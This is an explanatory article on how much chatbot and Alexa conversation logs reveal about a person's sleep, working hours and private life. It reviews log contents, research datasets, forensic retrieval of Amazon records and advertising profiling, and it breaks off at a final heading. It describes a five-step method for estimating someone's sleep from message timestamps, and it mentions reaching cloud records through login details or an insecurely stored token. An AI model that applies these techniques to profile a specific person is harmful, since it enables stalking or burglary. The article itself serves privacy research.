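# What chatbot conversation logs reveal about a person's daily routine and private life

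## What a conversation log contains and how inferences from it are tested

A conversation log is the stored record of a person's exchanges with a chatbot or voice assistant, together with the data attached to each message, such as its time and the device. People bring these systems their job applications, symptoms, recipes and family quarrels, some of them daily and for years, and the log keeps all of it in order. Researchers have therefore begun to ask how much of someone's routine and private life a person or program could reconstruct from these logs. Some details are stated in the text, but others have to be guessed, and how far those guesses can be relied on depends on how well they have been tested.

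Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to edit an email asking her manager for sick leave. She mentions that she woke up with a fever again and that she can still send the client handoff tonight. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) works through roughly this case (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of program behind a chatbot). The fever and the handoff are disclosures, personal facts that the user states in a message. The chatbot might also save a short note for later conversations, for instance that the user asked for help with a sick-leave email to her manager. These saved notes make up its memory. A program can also propose that she has an ongoing health problem, based on the word "again", and that she feels pressure to work while ill, based on the promised handoff. These are inferences, conclusions about the user that no message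 states.

Monteiro and colleagues needed the distinction for a study of how users react to such conclusions, but it also matters for reading other research. They point out that earlier privacy work often counts the extraction of a stated fact as "inference" too. A program that reports a fever after reading about one has only extracted a stated fact. If it reports a chronic illness, it has added general knowledge about sickness and offices to what the woman wrote, and it may be wrong, because she may just have caught a second cold.

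### What the log records

OpenAI lets people with personal accounts download their own history. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, the download is a ZIP file with the conversations in JSON, a text format that programs can read easily, plus other account data. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, collected such exports from 300 people and list what the files contain:

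- the text of the user's messages and of the chatbot's replies;
- an identifier for each conversation and each message;
- the creation time, the model that answered and the type of content;
- a list of the conversations that the user shared with others;
- the user's ratings of replies;
- uploaded and generated files, such as PDFs and images;
- a profile with the user's name, email address and phone number, which the researchers chose not to collect.

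The file also gives a title and an anonymity setting for each shared conversation, according to OpenAI's *Data Export*. It contains traces of saved memories too. When ChatGPT saves a note, it passes the note to an internal tool called "bio", and the tool's confirmation appears among the messages. Each entry points back to the one before it. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed these pointers from the confirmation to the note, and from the note to the user's message that had triggered it. Researchers can therefore easily see a memory together with the disclosure that led to it.

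Exports do not include conversations the user has already deleted, and people whose employer runs their account on a Business or Enterprise plan cannot export their conversations themselves.

The company holds more than the conversations. The September 10 version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the device's internet address, name and operating system, the dates and times of access, the time zone and the country. OpenAI also works out the general area a user connects from, and it receives GPS positions if the user allows that. It has the payment details of paying users and the address books of users who connect them. For users of the Free and Go plans, it keeps a history of the advertisements they viewed, and advertisers may pass on information about purchases. Researchers who study donated exports therefore usually work with less data than the provider could use. Voice assistants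 such as Amazon's Alexa have their own types of records.

Much of this material is metadata, which is data about a message other than its text. Metadata shows a usage pattern, meaning how often, when and for what someone uses the assistant. A routine is a regularity in the person's life outside the chat, such as a waking time, working hours or a weekly class, and the usage pattern alone may not reveal it. For example, if a log shows a first message at about 7:10 a.m. every weekday, the person might have just woken up, be sitting on a train or have come off a night shift, and the log doesn't record which. Converting a message's creation time to an hour of the person's day also requires knowing the time zone.

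Most published studies of timing describe usage patterns across whole populations. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, about 144,000 a day. On desktop computers, work and career was the leading topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Conversations about programming outnumbered those about games on weekdays, and the order reversed at weekends. This is good evidence that office hours affect chatbot use. But the study sampled conversations at random rather than following people from day to day, so it cannot show how well one person's hours could be inferred from their log.

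### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers get at conversation logs in four main ways, and each leaves out a different part of the population.

In data donation, users export their own logs and give them to researchers. Karnam and colleagues relied on the right of access in European data protection law and recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. They required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excluded light users, and only four of their 300 participants were 65 or older. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) draws on 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Two thirds of these donors were men, and all of them did paid online micro-work. The two researchers note that fewer donors held salaried office jobs than adults in general, which matters for any attempt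 to infer working hours from the logs. The sample also leaves out people who use Gemini or the assistant inside WhatsApp. Donors could also have deleted their most private conversations before exporting. Donation is still the strongest of the four for this question, because it can pair a long real history with facts the same person reported.

Public collections are larger but less detailed. *WildChat* (2024) contains conversations from a free chatbot service whose users agreed to their release. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that the service required no login and asked for consent twice. The extended version covers April 2023 to July 2025. According to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), it records each conversation's model, time, language, country and state, along with the request header (technical details from the browser) and a hashed IP address (an internet address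 turned into a code). The hashed address is the closest thing to a user identifier, but it is a poor one because several people can share an address, and the collection's creators noticed some addresses changing in the middle of a conversation.

Most of the codes also have little history attached. Karnam and colleagues counted about 2.6 million users in the extended collection, nearly 95% of them with a single conversation. Only 837 met the threshold the team had set for its own donors. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared the collection with the logs of some 12,000 randomly chosen users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat heavily overrepresents expert "power" users. They also found a large share of automated traffic, in which the same template recurs, and a template sent at three in the morning is not evidence that anyone was awake.

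*SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations collected from links that users of five chatbots had made public. It leaves out conversations that people didn't share, which presumably contain most of what is private. Only the ChatGPT and Grok conversations include times for individual messages.

Providers can draw on conversations from nearly all their users. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes a study of 1.5 million conversations, and Microsoft's Copilot sample is many times larger. The OpenAI study covered only logged-in users over 18 on consumer plans, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, and Microsoft left out company and school accounts. In the Copilot study, software assigned the topics and no human researcher read the conversations. That protects the users, but it also means that nobody compared a log with the life of the person who wrote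 it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also complain that the companies publish only summary statistics, which outsiders cannot re-analyse.

The last approach replaces real users with simulated ones. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, drew 240 profiles from a national health survey in the United States, 80 for each of three levels of psychological distress. One language model played the person in the profile and another played the chatbot. A separate model then read the conversation and tried to recover 21 attributes of the profile. This design lets the researchers check every inference against a known answer without exposing any real person's therapy-like confessions.

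*How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) lists the known faults of populations invented by language models, which under-represent some groups, repeat stereotypes and vary less than real people do. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) had several simulators carry out the same tasks as real users. The real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while six of the seven simulators averaged between 309 and 2,102. Simulated users in general also volunteered more about their relationships, past activities and plans, so a test on their logs will probably overstate what a real log reveals. To guard against this, Wang and colleagues instructed the simulated user to be brief and to treat personal information as private. They also compared the results with transcripts of real counselling and found a similar overall volume of disclosure. Counselling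 differs somewhat from typing to a chatbot, though, so their simulated logs may still reveal more than real ones.

### How researchers score an inference

To test an inference, a researcher needs a log, a conclusion drawn from it and an independent record of the truth. To test inference rather than reading, the researcher must first remove any messages that directly disclose the answer. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, used the donated histories of 1,057 ChatGPT users. They had a language model flag every message in which a user declared an age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then removed those messages. The same model inferred each user's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages, and the researchers compared its answers with information collected from the donors.

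Such comparisons usually produce a score called weighted F1. In an invented example, 80 of 100 users work days and 20 work nights. A program reads their logs and labels 15 of them as night workers, 10 of them correctly.

Precision is the share of the program's labels that are correct, here 10 out of 15, or 0.67. Recall is the share of the real night workers that the program found, 10 out of 20, or 0.50. The two pull against each other, since a program that labels only the most obvious cases will have high precision and low recall. F1 combines them:

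F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Group | Users | Labels given | Correct labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day workers | 80 | 85 | 75 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Night workers | 20 | 15 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

Weighted F1 averages the groups' F1 scores in proportion to group size, which gives 0.80 × 0.91 + 0.20 × 0.57, or about 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1.

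To judge the program's weighted F1 of 0.84, we need a baseline, the score of a simple method that the program ought to beat. The usual baseline gives everyone the most common answer. A rule that calls all 100 people day workers, without reading any logs, has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 1 for day workers, but it finds no night workers. Its weighted F1 is 0.71, so the program improves on it by 0.13. With 95 day workers and 5 night workers, the same rule would score 0.93.

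Zaman and Garimella's model scored 0.76 at inferring gender across all 1,057 users, of whom 697 were men. Always guessing "male" would score 0.52. In a subgroup of 212 Indian users, the model scored 0.88, but the subgroup had 174 men and 38 women, so always guessing "male" would score about 0.74. In both groups, the model covered roughly half the distance between that baseline and a perfect score. Most of the rise from 0.76 to 0.88 comes from the larger share of men in the subgroup, and very little from better inference.

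Small groups also have little effect on a weighted average. The model correctly identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over, but they made up less than 6% of the sample, so the failure hardly changed the overall score for age. That score was 0.51, compared with 0.23 for always guessing the most common age bracket. It was only slightly above the 0.48 that Zaman and Garimella got from a more demanding baseline, a conventional statistical model (XGBoost) that used measured features of the logs.

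## One person's life in four months of Alexa records

*Intelligent Virtual Assistant knows Your Life* (Chung and Lee, 2018) is the earliest direct demonstration that an assistant's logs can reveal someone's day. It came out four years before ChatGPT and has no scores or baselines. Chung and Lee collected what Amazon's servers held about one Alexa user from April 1 to July 31, 2017. The participant had five devices: two Echo Dots (small smart speakers), a Dash Wand (a handheld gadget for ordering groceries), a Fire tablet and a Fire TV. These produced about 2,000 entries over what the researchers count as 121 days. Chung and Lee used the entries to work out when the participant got up and went to bed, what interested them and where they drove.

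### What the servers held

The researchers already knew how to get the data. In an earlier study, Chung, Park and Lee (2017), in *Digital Forensic Approaches for Amazon Alexa Ecosystem*, had identified the undocumented requests by which Alexa's app and website fetch records from Amazon. Anyone who has the account's login details can send the same requests. For the 2017 participant, the replies contained eight types of record:

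| Record type | Content | Probable number |
|---|---|---|
| History | Every interaction with Alexa | About 1,900 |
| Shopping item | Shopping list | 47 |
| Task | To-do list | 14 |
| Eon card | Calendar entries | 6 |
| Notification card | Alarms and reminders | 6 |
| Puffin card | Restaurant searches | 5 |
| Traffic card | Traffic requests | 3 |
| Sport card | Sports information | 1 |

Chung and Lee published only percentages, and only for the seven types below History, so the counts here are reconstructed. Sport cards made up 1.22% of the total, or 1 in 82, and the other six percentages are also whole multiples of 1/82, so the seven types almost certainly held 82 records together. History makes up the rest of the 2,000 and overlaps with the other types, because every event also leaves a History entry.

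Every record has a timestamp that counts from the start of 1970 in universal time. Chung and colleagues reproduce a to-do item, "do the laundry", with the creation time 1480350314486, in milliseconds. That is 4:25 p.m. universal time on November 28, 2016, or 11:25 a.m. in New York and 1:25 the next morning in Seoul. Alexa's settings for each device include its time zone, so it is easy to convert the timestamps to local time.

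### What the participant had told Alexa

Much of what the study recovered was stated outright and required no inference. On April 3 the participant set an alarm for 7:50 a.m. on weekdays and another for 9:30 a.m. at weekends. Two days later they added one for 5:30 p.m. every day. The published extract from the calendar and to-do list for May includes a swimming class, brunch with Sarah, picking up Peter, a baking class, the market, a presentation and a film, each with a date and time. The participant planned to pick up Peter at 1 p.m. on May 10, for example. The entries show only plans, though, and don't show whether the participant kept them.

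These seven appointments are about a third of the roughly 20 calendar and to-do records from the four months. Neither class appears twice in the extract, so the extract doesn't establish a weekly routine.

The traffic cards contain addresses because a user has to save a starting point and a destination before Alexa can answer a question such as "What is my commute?" Each card records both addresses, the coordinates of the search, the distance, the expected travel time and the time of the request. Chung and Lee drew the route on a map and suggested that such addresses might be someone's home, school or workplace. The cards don't show which of these an address is or whether the participant drove the route, so both have to be inferred. The participant made only three such requests in four months, too few to show when they usually travelled.

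The evidence for the participant's interests is weaker than the paper's wording suggests. The participant's top seven shopping keywords were Tide (a laundry detergent), iPhone, lemon, pineapple, bread, coffee beans and green apples. Most households buy detergent and bread, so these items hardly distinguish the participant from anyone else. Chung and Lee also write that the participant "frequently" looked for Chinese and Japanese restaurants, but there were probably only five restaurant cards. The only evidence of an interest in sport is one card about Manchester United, which a guest or a child could have prompted.

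### What Chung and Lee had to infer

No record shows when the participant woke, ate dinner or fell asleep. On most days, the first request to Alexa came between 8:00 and 10:10 a.m. If the participant made it, they were awake by then, but they could have been up for hours. The 7:50 weekday alarm narrows down the waking time considerably. The 9:30 weekend alarm could also explain the later first requests, but Chung and Lee don't report weekdays and weekends separately. The alarms the participant set are therefore better evidence of when they woke than the timing of requests, which adds fairly little. Chung and Lee list no alarm settings after April 5, so it's unclear whether the participant was still getting up at those hours in July.

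The only evidence of the participant's bedtime was that they usually did not use the devices after 11 p.m., when they could have been asleep, reading, or out for the evening. Chung and Lee inferred a bedtime from the general observation that people rest and go to sleep between 10 p.m. and midnight. They made a similar inference about dinner, reasoning that people go home around 5 p.m. to prepare and eat it. The daily alarm at 5:30 p.m. might have been for dinner, but it could just as easily have been a reminder to take medicine.

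Their only source for these norms is a survey for the radio industry, and it supports very little of this. Lazovick (2015), in *WAKE ME UP*, reports when 1,550 Americans aged 18 to 54 said they had woken that morning. The survey ran only on weekdays and covered only people who were up before 10 a.m. The published results don't mention dinner or bedtime. They also conflict with Chung and Lee's statement that most people wake between 6:30 and 8:00 on weekdays. More than half of the respondents were awake by 6:30 and 17% slept past 8:00, so fewer than a third woke in between. Such norms also change. According to Edison Research's *What Time Do Americans Wake Up?* (2025), most Americans now get up slightly later than they did before the pandemic.

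A better survey would have helped only a little, because a population norm is wrong for people with unusual hours. It gives a night-shift nurse the same bedtime as an office worker.

More seriously, Chung and Lee had no independent record of the participant's sleep. They report no diary, wearable sensor or interview in which the participant confirmed or corrected the times, so they could not calculate how many minutes off the estimates were, or tell whether the logs were more accurate than assuming that the participant got up when the alarm rang. Estimating sleep from message times is possible in principle, but a single unchecked case gives no error rate. The paper also leaves out the participant's age, job and household. Other people may have spoken to the speakers or the television, and the researchers don't say whether they used the stored recordings to tell voices apart.

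Chung and Lee warned that criminals could use stolen logs for stalking or burglary. The alarms, appointments and addresses alone make that a reasonable concern, even if the sleep estimate is unreliable.

### Alexa records as evidence

Most of the other early work on these records came from digital forensics, which recovers evidence for criminal investigations. Its findings describe Amazon's systems as they were between 2017 and 2024. *Using Amazon Alexa APIs as a Source of Digital Evidence* (Krueger and McKeown, 2020) describes a suspected murder in Arkansas in 2015, in which police seized an Echo and Amazon released its data after the suspect agreed. After a double homicide in January 2017, a judge ordered Amazon to hand over recordings and information about the phones paired with an Echo in the house.

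Krueger and McKeown also summarise a study by Orr and Sanchez, who had a family use an Echo for ten weeks and then retrieved the data, mainly from the Alexa website. They found dated voice requests, traffic information with locations, and shopping and to-do lists. Orr and Sanchez concluded that investigators could learn a good deal about a suspect from such data, but should always combine it with other evidence. Inferences about a person's routine also need other evidence to support them.

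In their own experiment, Krueger and McKeown gave two generations of Echo Dot the same set of invented commands and recorded everything the website then fetched. A weather request, for example, returned the device's default location, so the time and the device could hint at who was at home. Amazon also kept recordings made when a device mistook another sound for its wake word. These can capture background conversation that nobody meant to send.

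They then tested what happened when a user deleted an interaction, and found that it depended on the menu:

- The "History" menu removed the written entry and the voice recording.
- "Remove card" removed the card from the home page, but left the recording and the entry in the activity log.
- The voice history in the privacy settings removed the recording, but left the written entries and their timestamps.

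None of the three ways of clearing the history affected the other records. If someone added an item to a shopping list by voice and then deleted the command, the item and the time they added it stayed on the list. If the participant in the 2017 study had cleared their history in any of these ways, their shopping and to-do lists would presumably have survived.

Deleted material could also survive on the user's own devices. In about two months of tests with two Echo Dots, Chung and colleagues found copies of Amazon's records in the temporary files of the Android app and the Chrome browser. These copies existed only if the user had opened the relevant menus, and newer files could overwrite them. Investigators still needed the user's login details to get the records in the cloud. Crasselt and Pugliese (2024), in *Started Off Local, Now We're in the Cloud*, got around this on the Echo Show 15,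 a large smart display that stored an access token (a kind of temporary key) insecurely. With the token, they reached the owner's voice requests, calendars, contacts, conversations, photos and videos in Amazon's cloud.

This research shows how much data someone could retrieve, but it did not measure how often an investigator would draw the right conclusion about a person's habits.

### The interests Amazon assigned to test accounts

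Amazon was also drawing conclusions from Alexa use in this period, for advertising. In *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues (2023) created nine artificial customers, each with its own Amazon account, Echo, internet address and theme, such as fashion, dating or religion. For each one, the researchers installed the 50 most-reviewed Alexa apps, or "skills", in that category, and a synthetic voice read out sample commands. A tenth account, the control, used no skills. They then asked Amazon three times for the data it held on each account, including the advertising interests listed for it.

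Only three of the nine personas received any:

| Persona | After installing skills | 8 days after using them | 31 days after using them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health & Fitness | Electronics; DIY and tools | DIY and tools | No file returned |
| Fashion & Style | None | Beauty and personal care; fashion; video entertainment | Fashion; video entertainment |
| Smart Home | None | Electronics; DIY and tools; home and kitchen | Pet supplies; DIY and tools; home and kitchen |

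Unlike Chung and Lee, Iqbal and colleagues knew which interests to expect, because they had chosen the personas' themes. Some of the labels were sensible, but the persona built from pet skills received no interests, and the smart-home persona was given pet supplies. The disclosed interests may also be incomplete, since Amazon returned no interest file for five of the ten accounts at the last request.

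Advertisers' bids provide some indirect evidence that Alexa use affected advertising. The researchers visited websites while logged in to each account and recorded how much advertisers bid to show it an ad. Installing skills made no discernible difference to the bids. After the synthetic voice had used the skills, the median bids for the nine personas were about two to five times the control's, and the difference was statistically significant for six of them. The paper's most striking figure, bids up to 30 times higher, compares the top bids for the Health & Fitness persona with the control's average. That persona's bids as a whole did not differ significantly from the control's.

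The audit shows that Amazon inferred advertising interests from Alexa use, but the interests Amazon disclosed were broad shopping categories and revealed nothing about anyone's hours or habits. At the time of the research, Amazon's policies did not clearly mention this practice. The company described it on its Alexa privacy pages after Iqbal and colleagues released an early version of the paper.

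### What Amazon keeps in 2026

Amazon has since released Alexa+, a newer version that can hold longer conversations and summarise files. It is now free for all Amazon Prime members, as Hively reported in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (2026). People can use it on Echo devices and tablets, in the app and on the web, so an Alexa log can now include typed conversations much like those with ChatGPT.

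According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, the device sends a recording of a spoken request to the cloud, where Amazon transcribes it and may group it with related requests into a "chat". Users can review and delete recordings, transcripts and typed requests, or have Amazon delete them 3 or 18 months after the last request in a chat. Amazon's *Delete Alexa Voice Recordings and Transcripts Automatically* explains that the "Don't save" option stops the company from saving voice recordings, but transcripts and typed requests remain until a chat has been inactive for 30 days. A month of transcripts is still a dated record of someone's morning and evening requests. Alexa+ users must make these deletions in the settings because, according to Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History*, they can't make them by voice.

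Deleting Alexa recordings does not erase all the data associated with them. In 2019 Amazon confirmed to a US senator that it kept some data after users had erased their recordings (Silicon Republic, *Amazon keeps some of your Alexa data indefinitely*, 2019). Amazon now says that after a user deletes a chat, it may keep records of the actions Alexa took, the products the user searched for and other information the user provided. One reason it gives is to keep reminders, alarms, shopping lists and tasks working. Alarms were the most useful evidence of when Chung and Lee's participant woke up.

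Amazon can also draw on sources that Chung and Lee did not have. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* explains that when a user links an email account, the company stores content from the emails, such as contacts and upcoming events. If a user creates a voice ID, Alexa can recognise who is speaking, which would help when several people share a device. Some Echo devices use ultrasound, and in some cases wifi signals, to detect whether anyone is nearby, and they notify the cloud so that a feature such as automatic lighting can respond. Amazon still uses interactions for advertising, though customers can turn off interest-based advertisements from Amazon on Alexa.

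Connected appliances may come closest to recording a person's routine directly. Alexa can receive a new thermostat setting even when someone changes it by hand. Customers can have this history deleted after 3 or 18 months, but Amazon may then keep a summary, for instance that the thermostat "is usually turned down at night" or that a certain light is often on in the evening. This is better evidence of a household's evenings than a lack of voice requests after 11 p.m., but it doesn't show who turned the thermostat down or when they fell asleep.

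## Estimating sleep, working hours and weekly habits from message times

Chung and Lee took the Alexa participant's bedtime from the hour when requests usually stopped. A chatbot log allows a more careful version of this estimate, which uses only the times of the messages and not their text. Someone holding a person's ChatGPT export could work through it in five steps:

1. Keep the messages that the user sent and convert their times to the user's local time.
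2. Merge messages sent close together into one chat and keep its starting time. Ten questions in ten minutes show that someone was awake, but they show it only once.
3. Count the chats in each hour of the day over several weeks, and find the longest stretch of hours that is regularly empty.
4. Go through the log day by day, noting the first chat after the quiet stretch and the last chat before the next one.
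5. Compare weekdays with weekends.

Calendar days are awkward for step 4, because a chat at 12:40 a.m. on Sunday belongs to Saturday evening. *A Non-negative Matrix Factorization Based Method for Quantifying Rhythms of Activity* (Aledavood, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2020) handles the same problem in phone records by starting each 24-hour period at 3 p.m. and treating the longest gap within it as sleep. It then uses each person's most common times, so that a few odd nights would not affect the estimate.

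Step 1 is harder if the log does not record the time zone. Della Negra, Cinelli and Samory (2026), in *Reddit's Globalization over Twenty Years*, inferred the time zones of discussion groups on Reddit by assuming that each group is least active at about 4 a.m. local time. On average, this rule came within an hour of the right answer. It is much riskier for one person, because a Londoner who sleeps from 4 a.m. to noon leaves the same timestamps as a New Yorker who sleeps from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. Anyone who uses the quiet hours to find the time zone has assumed a normal bedtime, so they can't use the same hours to estimate that person's bedtime.

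Suppose an invented user gets up at 7 a.m. on workdays and falls asleep at 11 p.m. the night before. They start about one chat per waking hour, roughly as often as the Alexa participant made requests. One week of their log might look like this, if the following Monday also begins at 7:25:

| Day | First chat | Last chat | Quiet time until the next chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 7:25 a.m. | 10:20 p.m. | 10 h 30 min |
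| Tuesday | 8:50 a.m. | 8:15 p.m. | 10 h 55 min |
| Wednesday | 7:10 a.m. | 10:50 p.m. | 9 h 30 min |
| Thursday | 8:20 a.m. | 10:00 p.m. | 10 h 15 min |
| Friday | 8:15 a.m. | 12:20 a.m. | 9 h 20 min |
| Saturday | 9:40 a.m. | 12:40 a.m. | 9 h 40 min |
| Sunday | 10:20 a.m. | 10:35 p.m. | 8 h 50 min |

On the five nights before a workday, the last chat comes at 10 p.m. on average and the next one at 8 a.m. The log has a ten-hour gap, but the user sleeps for only eight of those hours. At the weekend, the first chat comes at 10 a.m. on average, two hours later than on workdays. This difference is more reliable than either time alone, because the delay between waking and opening the chatbot cancels out if it is the same on both kinds of day.

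### How much the quiet period overstates sleep

The two extra hours in the example follow from how often the user starts a chat. Suppose a person starts chats at random while awake, at an average rate of r an hour. The chance that they have started none within t hours of waking is e^(−rt), so the first chat comes an average of 1/r hours after waking. The same calculation, run backwards from bedtime, puts the last chat an average of 1/r hours before sleep. The quiet period therefore lasts as long as the person's sleep plus about 2/r hours.

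| Chats per waking hour (r) | Chats in a 16-hour day | Average delay at each end | Sleep overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 1 | 16 | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 hours | 4 hours |

Eight chats a day is already a lot compared with the 1,252 donors in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study, who contributed about 162 conversations each. Even if every donor had started all of theirs within three months, that would be fewer than two a day. But people return to old conversations, so they probably chat more often than this count suggests.

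At two chats a day, the simple formula fails because it adds 16 hours to the night, which leaves no day. The same random model still works if we ignore days without chats, about one in seven. On the remaining days, the first chat comes about five and a half hours after waking and the last about five and a half hours before sleep. Someone who sleeps for eight hours then appears to be inactive for 19 hours. Researchers who work with phone data would reject most such nights. *Trait-like nocturnal sleep behavior identified by combining wearable, phone-use, and self-report data*, for example, excludes any apparent sleep longer than 13 hours, since the gap may only mean that the recording app lost its connection.

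More weeks of data do not remove the error, because the delays always lengthen the gap. An analyst who trusts the random model can shorten the gap by 1/r at each end, which moves the invented user's workday times to 7 a.m. and 11 p.m. The correction works this well only because the example follows the model. It also corrects only the average. At one chat an hour, the estimate for a single night is typically still off by 1.4 hours in either direction.

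The earliest chat over many days can also help estimate when a user wakes up. If the user always gets up at 7 and starts one chat an hour, the earliest chat in 20 workdays comes on average three minutes after waking. But a single chat before an early flight would make the estimate too early.

### Where the assumptions fail

People tend to send messages in clusters rather than at random, with most messages quickly following another and a few coming after a long break. Yan and colleagues measured how long users took to send their next message in conversations that the users had shared. For ChatGPT, the median was 93 seconds and the mean was about 26 minutes, even with the longest 1% of delays excluded. A day with 64 messages may therefore contain only a handful of separate chats. Someone who put all 64 into the formula would then expect an error of half an hour when the real error was several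 hours.

The rate of messages also changes over the day. Della Negra and colleagues describe Meyerson and colleagues' earlier model of Reddit users' bedtimes, in which posting is steady during waking hours and falls around bedtime. Fitting such a curve uses more of the data than finding the longest gap between messages, but it still requires knowing the person's time zone.

Message times also depend on what people use a chatbot for. *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026) found that students used a study assistant called Syntea most around 11 a.m., and more on weekdays than at weekends. In *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025), use of a computer science course assistant stayed high from 6 p.m. to 1 a.m. The difference probably reflects how the students' courses work more than when they sleep. Likewise,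 someone who uses a chatbot only at their office desk may send no messages from 6 p.m. to 9 a.m.

Other problems come from who or what produced the messages, and where:

- **Travel.** A New Yorker who gets up at 7 a.m. during a week in London appears to be up at 2 a.m. if the analyst keeps using New York time.
- **Shared accounts.** If one person sleeps from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. and another from 1 to 9 a.m., a busy shared account may be quiet for only five hours. The estimate is then too short rather than too long.
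- **Scheduled tasks.** A chatbot that prepares a news summary at 6 a.m. every day adds entries to the log whether or not the user is awake. An analyst who doesn't filter them out will find a very punctual early riser.

Working hours are harder to estimate than sleep because people can't chat while they are asleep, but some do chat while they work. An office worker might start most of their chats between 9 and 5, while a bus driver might start none until the end of a shift. A job can therefore appear as a stretch with many chats or a stretch with none. Comparing weekdays with weekends helps to find these stretches, but not for people who work weekends or rotating shifts.

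Detecting weekly habits requires a long log, because a week has many hours and some will look special by chance. Suppose a user has a 30% chance of starting a chat in any given evening hour, and we look at five hours each evening, or 35 a week. After eight weeks, about two of the 35 will still be empty by chance, so an empty hour at 7 p.m. on Tuesdays is poor evidence that the user has a class then. After 16 weeks, only about one log in nine would have an hour left empty by chance. Regular activity is stronger evidence than regular silence, because a chat in the same hour in all eight weeks would almost never happen by chance. Its timing alone still wouldn't reveal whether the user was at a class, cooking dinner or waiting for a train.

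### Tests on phones and social media

No published study appears to have compared a routine inferred from chatbot timestamps with a sleep diary, a wearable sensor or a work schedule. The nearest evidence comes from phones. In *Capturing sleep–wake cycles by using day-to-day smartphone touchscreen interactions*, Borger, Huber and Ghosh (2019) recorded when 79 people, mostly in their early twenties, touched their phone screens over about 1,400 nights. The participants also kept a sleep diary and wore a wrist motion sensor, a standard way to estimate sleep called actigraphy. The researchers counted the longest gap between touches during the usual inactive part of the day as sleep.

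They report the agreement as R², the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for:

| Estimate from phone touches | Compared with wrist sensor | Compared with diary |
|---|---|---|
| Time of falling asleep | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Time of waking | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Length of sleep | 0.28 | 0.59 |

The phone data showed when people slept much more accurately than how long they slept. Errors in the estimated start and end of sleep both affect the estimated length, and sleep probably varies less in length than in timing, so errors of the same size matter more for length. The method also overestimated sleep for light phone users and underestimated it for heavy ones, with the errors balancing out at about 3,200 touches a day. Someone who sends 30 chatbot messages a day leaves less than 1% as many timestamps. Borger and colleagues add that their method can't detect daytime naps and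 may not work for shift workers.

*Smartphones as Sleep Duration Sensors* (Ciman and Wac, 2019) estimated the sleep of 14 people from the times when their phones were in use. The estimates differed from those of smartwatches by 24 minutes on average.

Phones track sleep well partly because people use them just before and after sleeping. In *Agreement between smartphone-based mobile sensing and actigraphy sleep metrics in young people*, a study of young people with bipolar disorder, 70% of participants said they usually put the phone down less than five minutes before bed. All of them checked it within five minutes of waking, used it as their alarm, or both. These habits remove most of the delay that the random model predicts. A chatbot log would be similarly accurate only if people also opened the chatbot last thing at night and first thing in the morning.

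Aledavood, Kivimäki and colleagues analysed a year of screen records from 400 students, after excluding about as many whose data were too sparse. Heavy phone use at night had a correlation of 0.72 with a late bedtime. However, the researchers had calculated the bedtimes from the same screen records, so the correlation can't be used to check whether those bedtimes were right.

Social media posts are closer to chatbot messages in number, and they give a much weaker result. In *High Academic Performance Is Associated with Shorter Sleep and Later Bedtimes*, Dokuka and Smirnov (2020) collected 781,386 public posts by 3,483 young Russians on the social network VK, or about 224 per person over up to ten years. The researchers used each person's latest weekday post between 7 p.m. and 5 a.m. as a proxy for bedtime in autumn 2018, when a survey had asked the same people about their sleep.

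The correlation between the posts and people's reported bedtimes was 0.23, so the posts accounted for about 5% of the variation. The average weekday bedtime in the survey was 11:43 p.m. Predicting each person's bedtime from the posts would reduce the typical error by less than 3% compared with guessing the average for everyone.

The same posts can still give a reasonable estimate of how groups differ, even though they reveal almost nothing about one student's bedtime. According to the survey, students who had scored 100 points higher on an international reading test went to bed about 20 minutes later. In the corresponding analysis of posts from 514 people, the latest post came about 15 minutes later for the same difference in score.

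There is also good evidence that people have their own daily rhythms. Aledavood, Lehmann and Saramäki (2015), in *On the Digital Daily Cycles of Individuals*, used eight weeks of calls, text messages and emails from four datasets, each with 47 to 431 active users. They split each person's records into two four-week halves and compared the share of activity in each hour of the day. On average, a person's second half resembled their own first half more than it resembled other people's records.

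In *Quantifying the Persistence of Daily Routines*, Luong and Aledavood (2026) found something similar in sleep, movement and device data from 1,086 people over about 153,000 days. They sorted the days into eight types, and on average a person's two most common types made up 58% of their days. In the study of American office workers, the average distance between two halves of one person's record was 0.116, compared with 0.148 between different people, though the two ranges overlap.

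These studies support one assumption behind the timestamp method, that there is a stable pattern to find. They don't show that an analyst could tell what the person was doing at those hours.

### What chatbot rhythms show about a population

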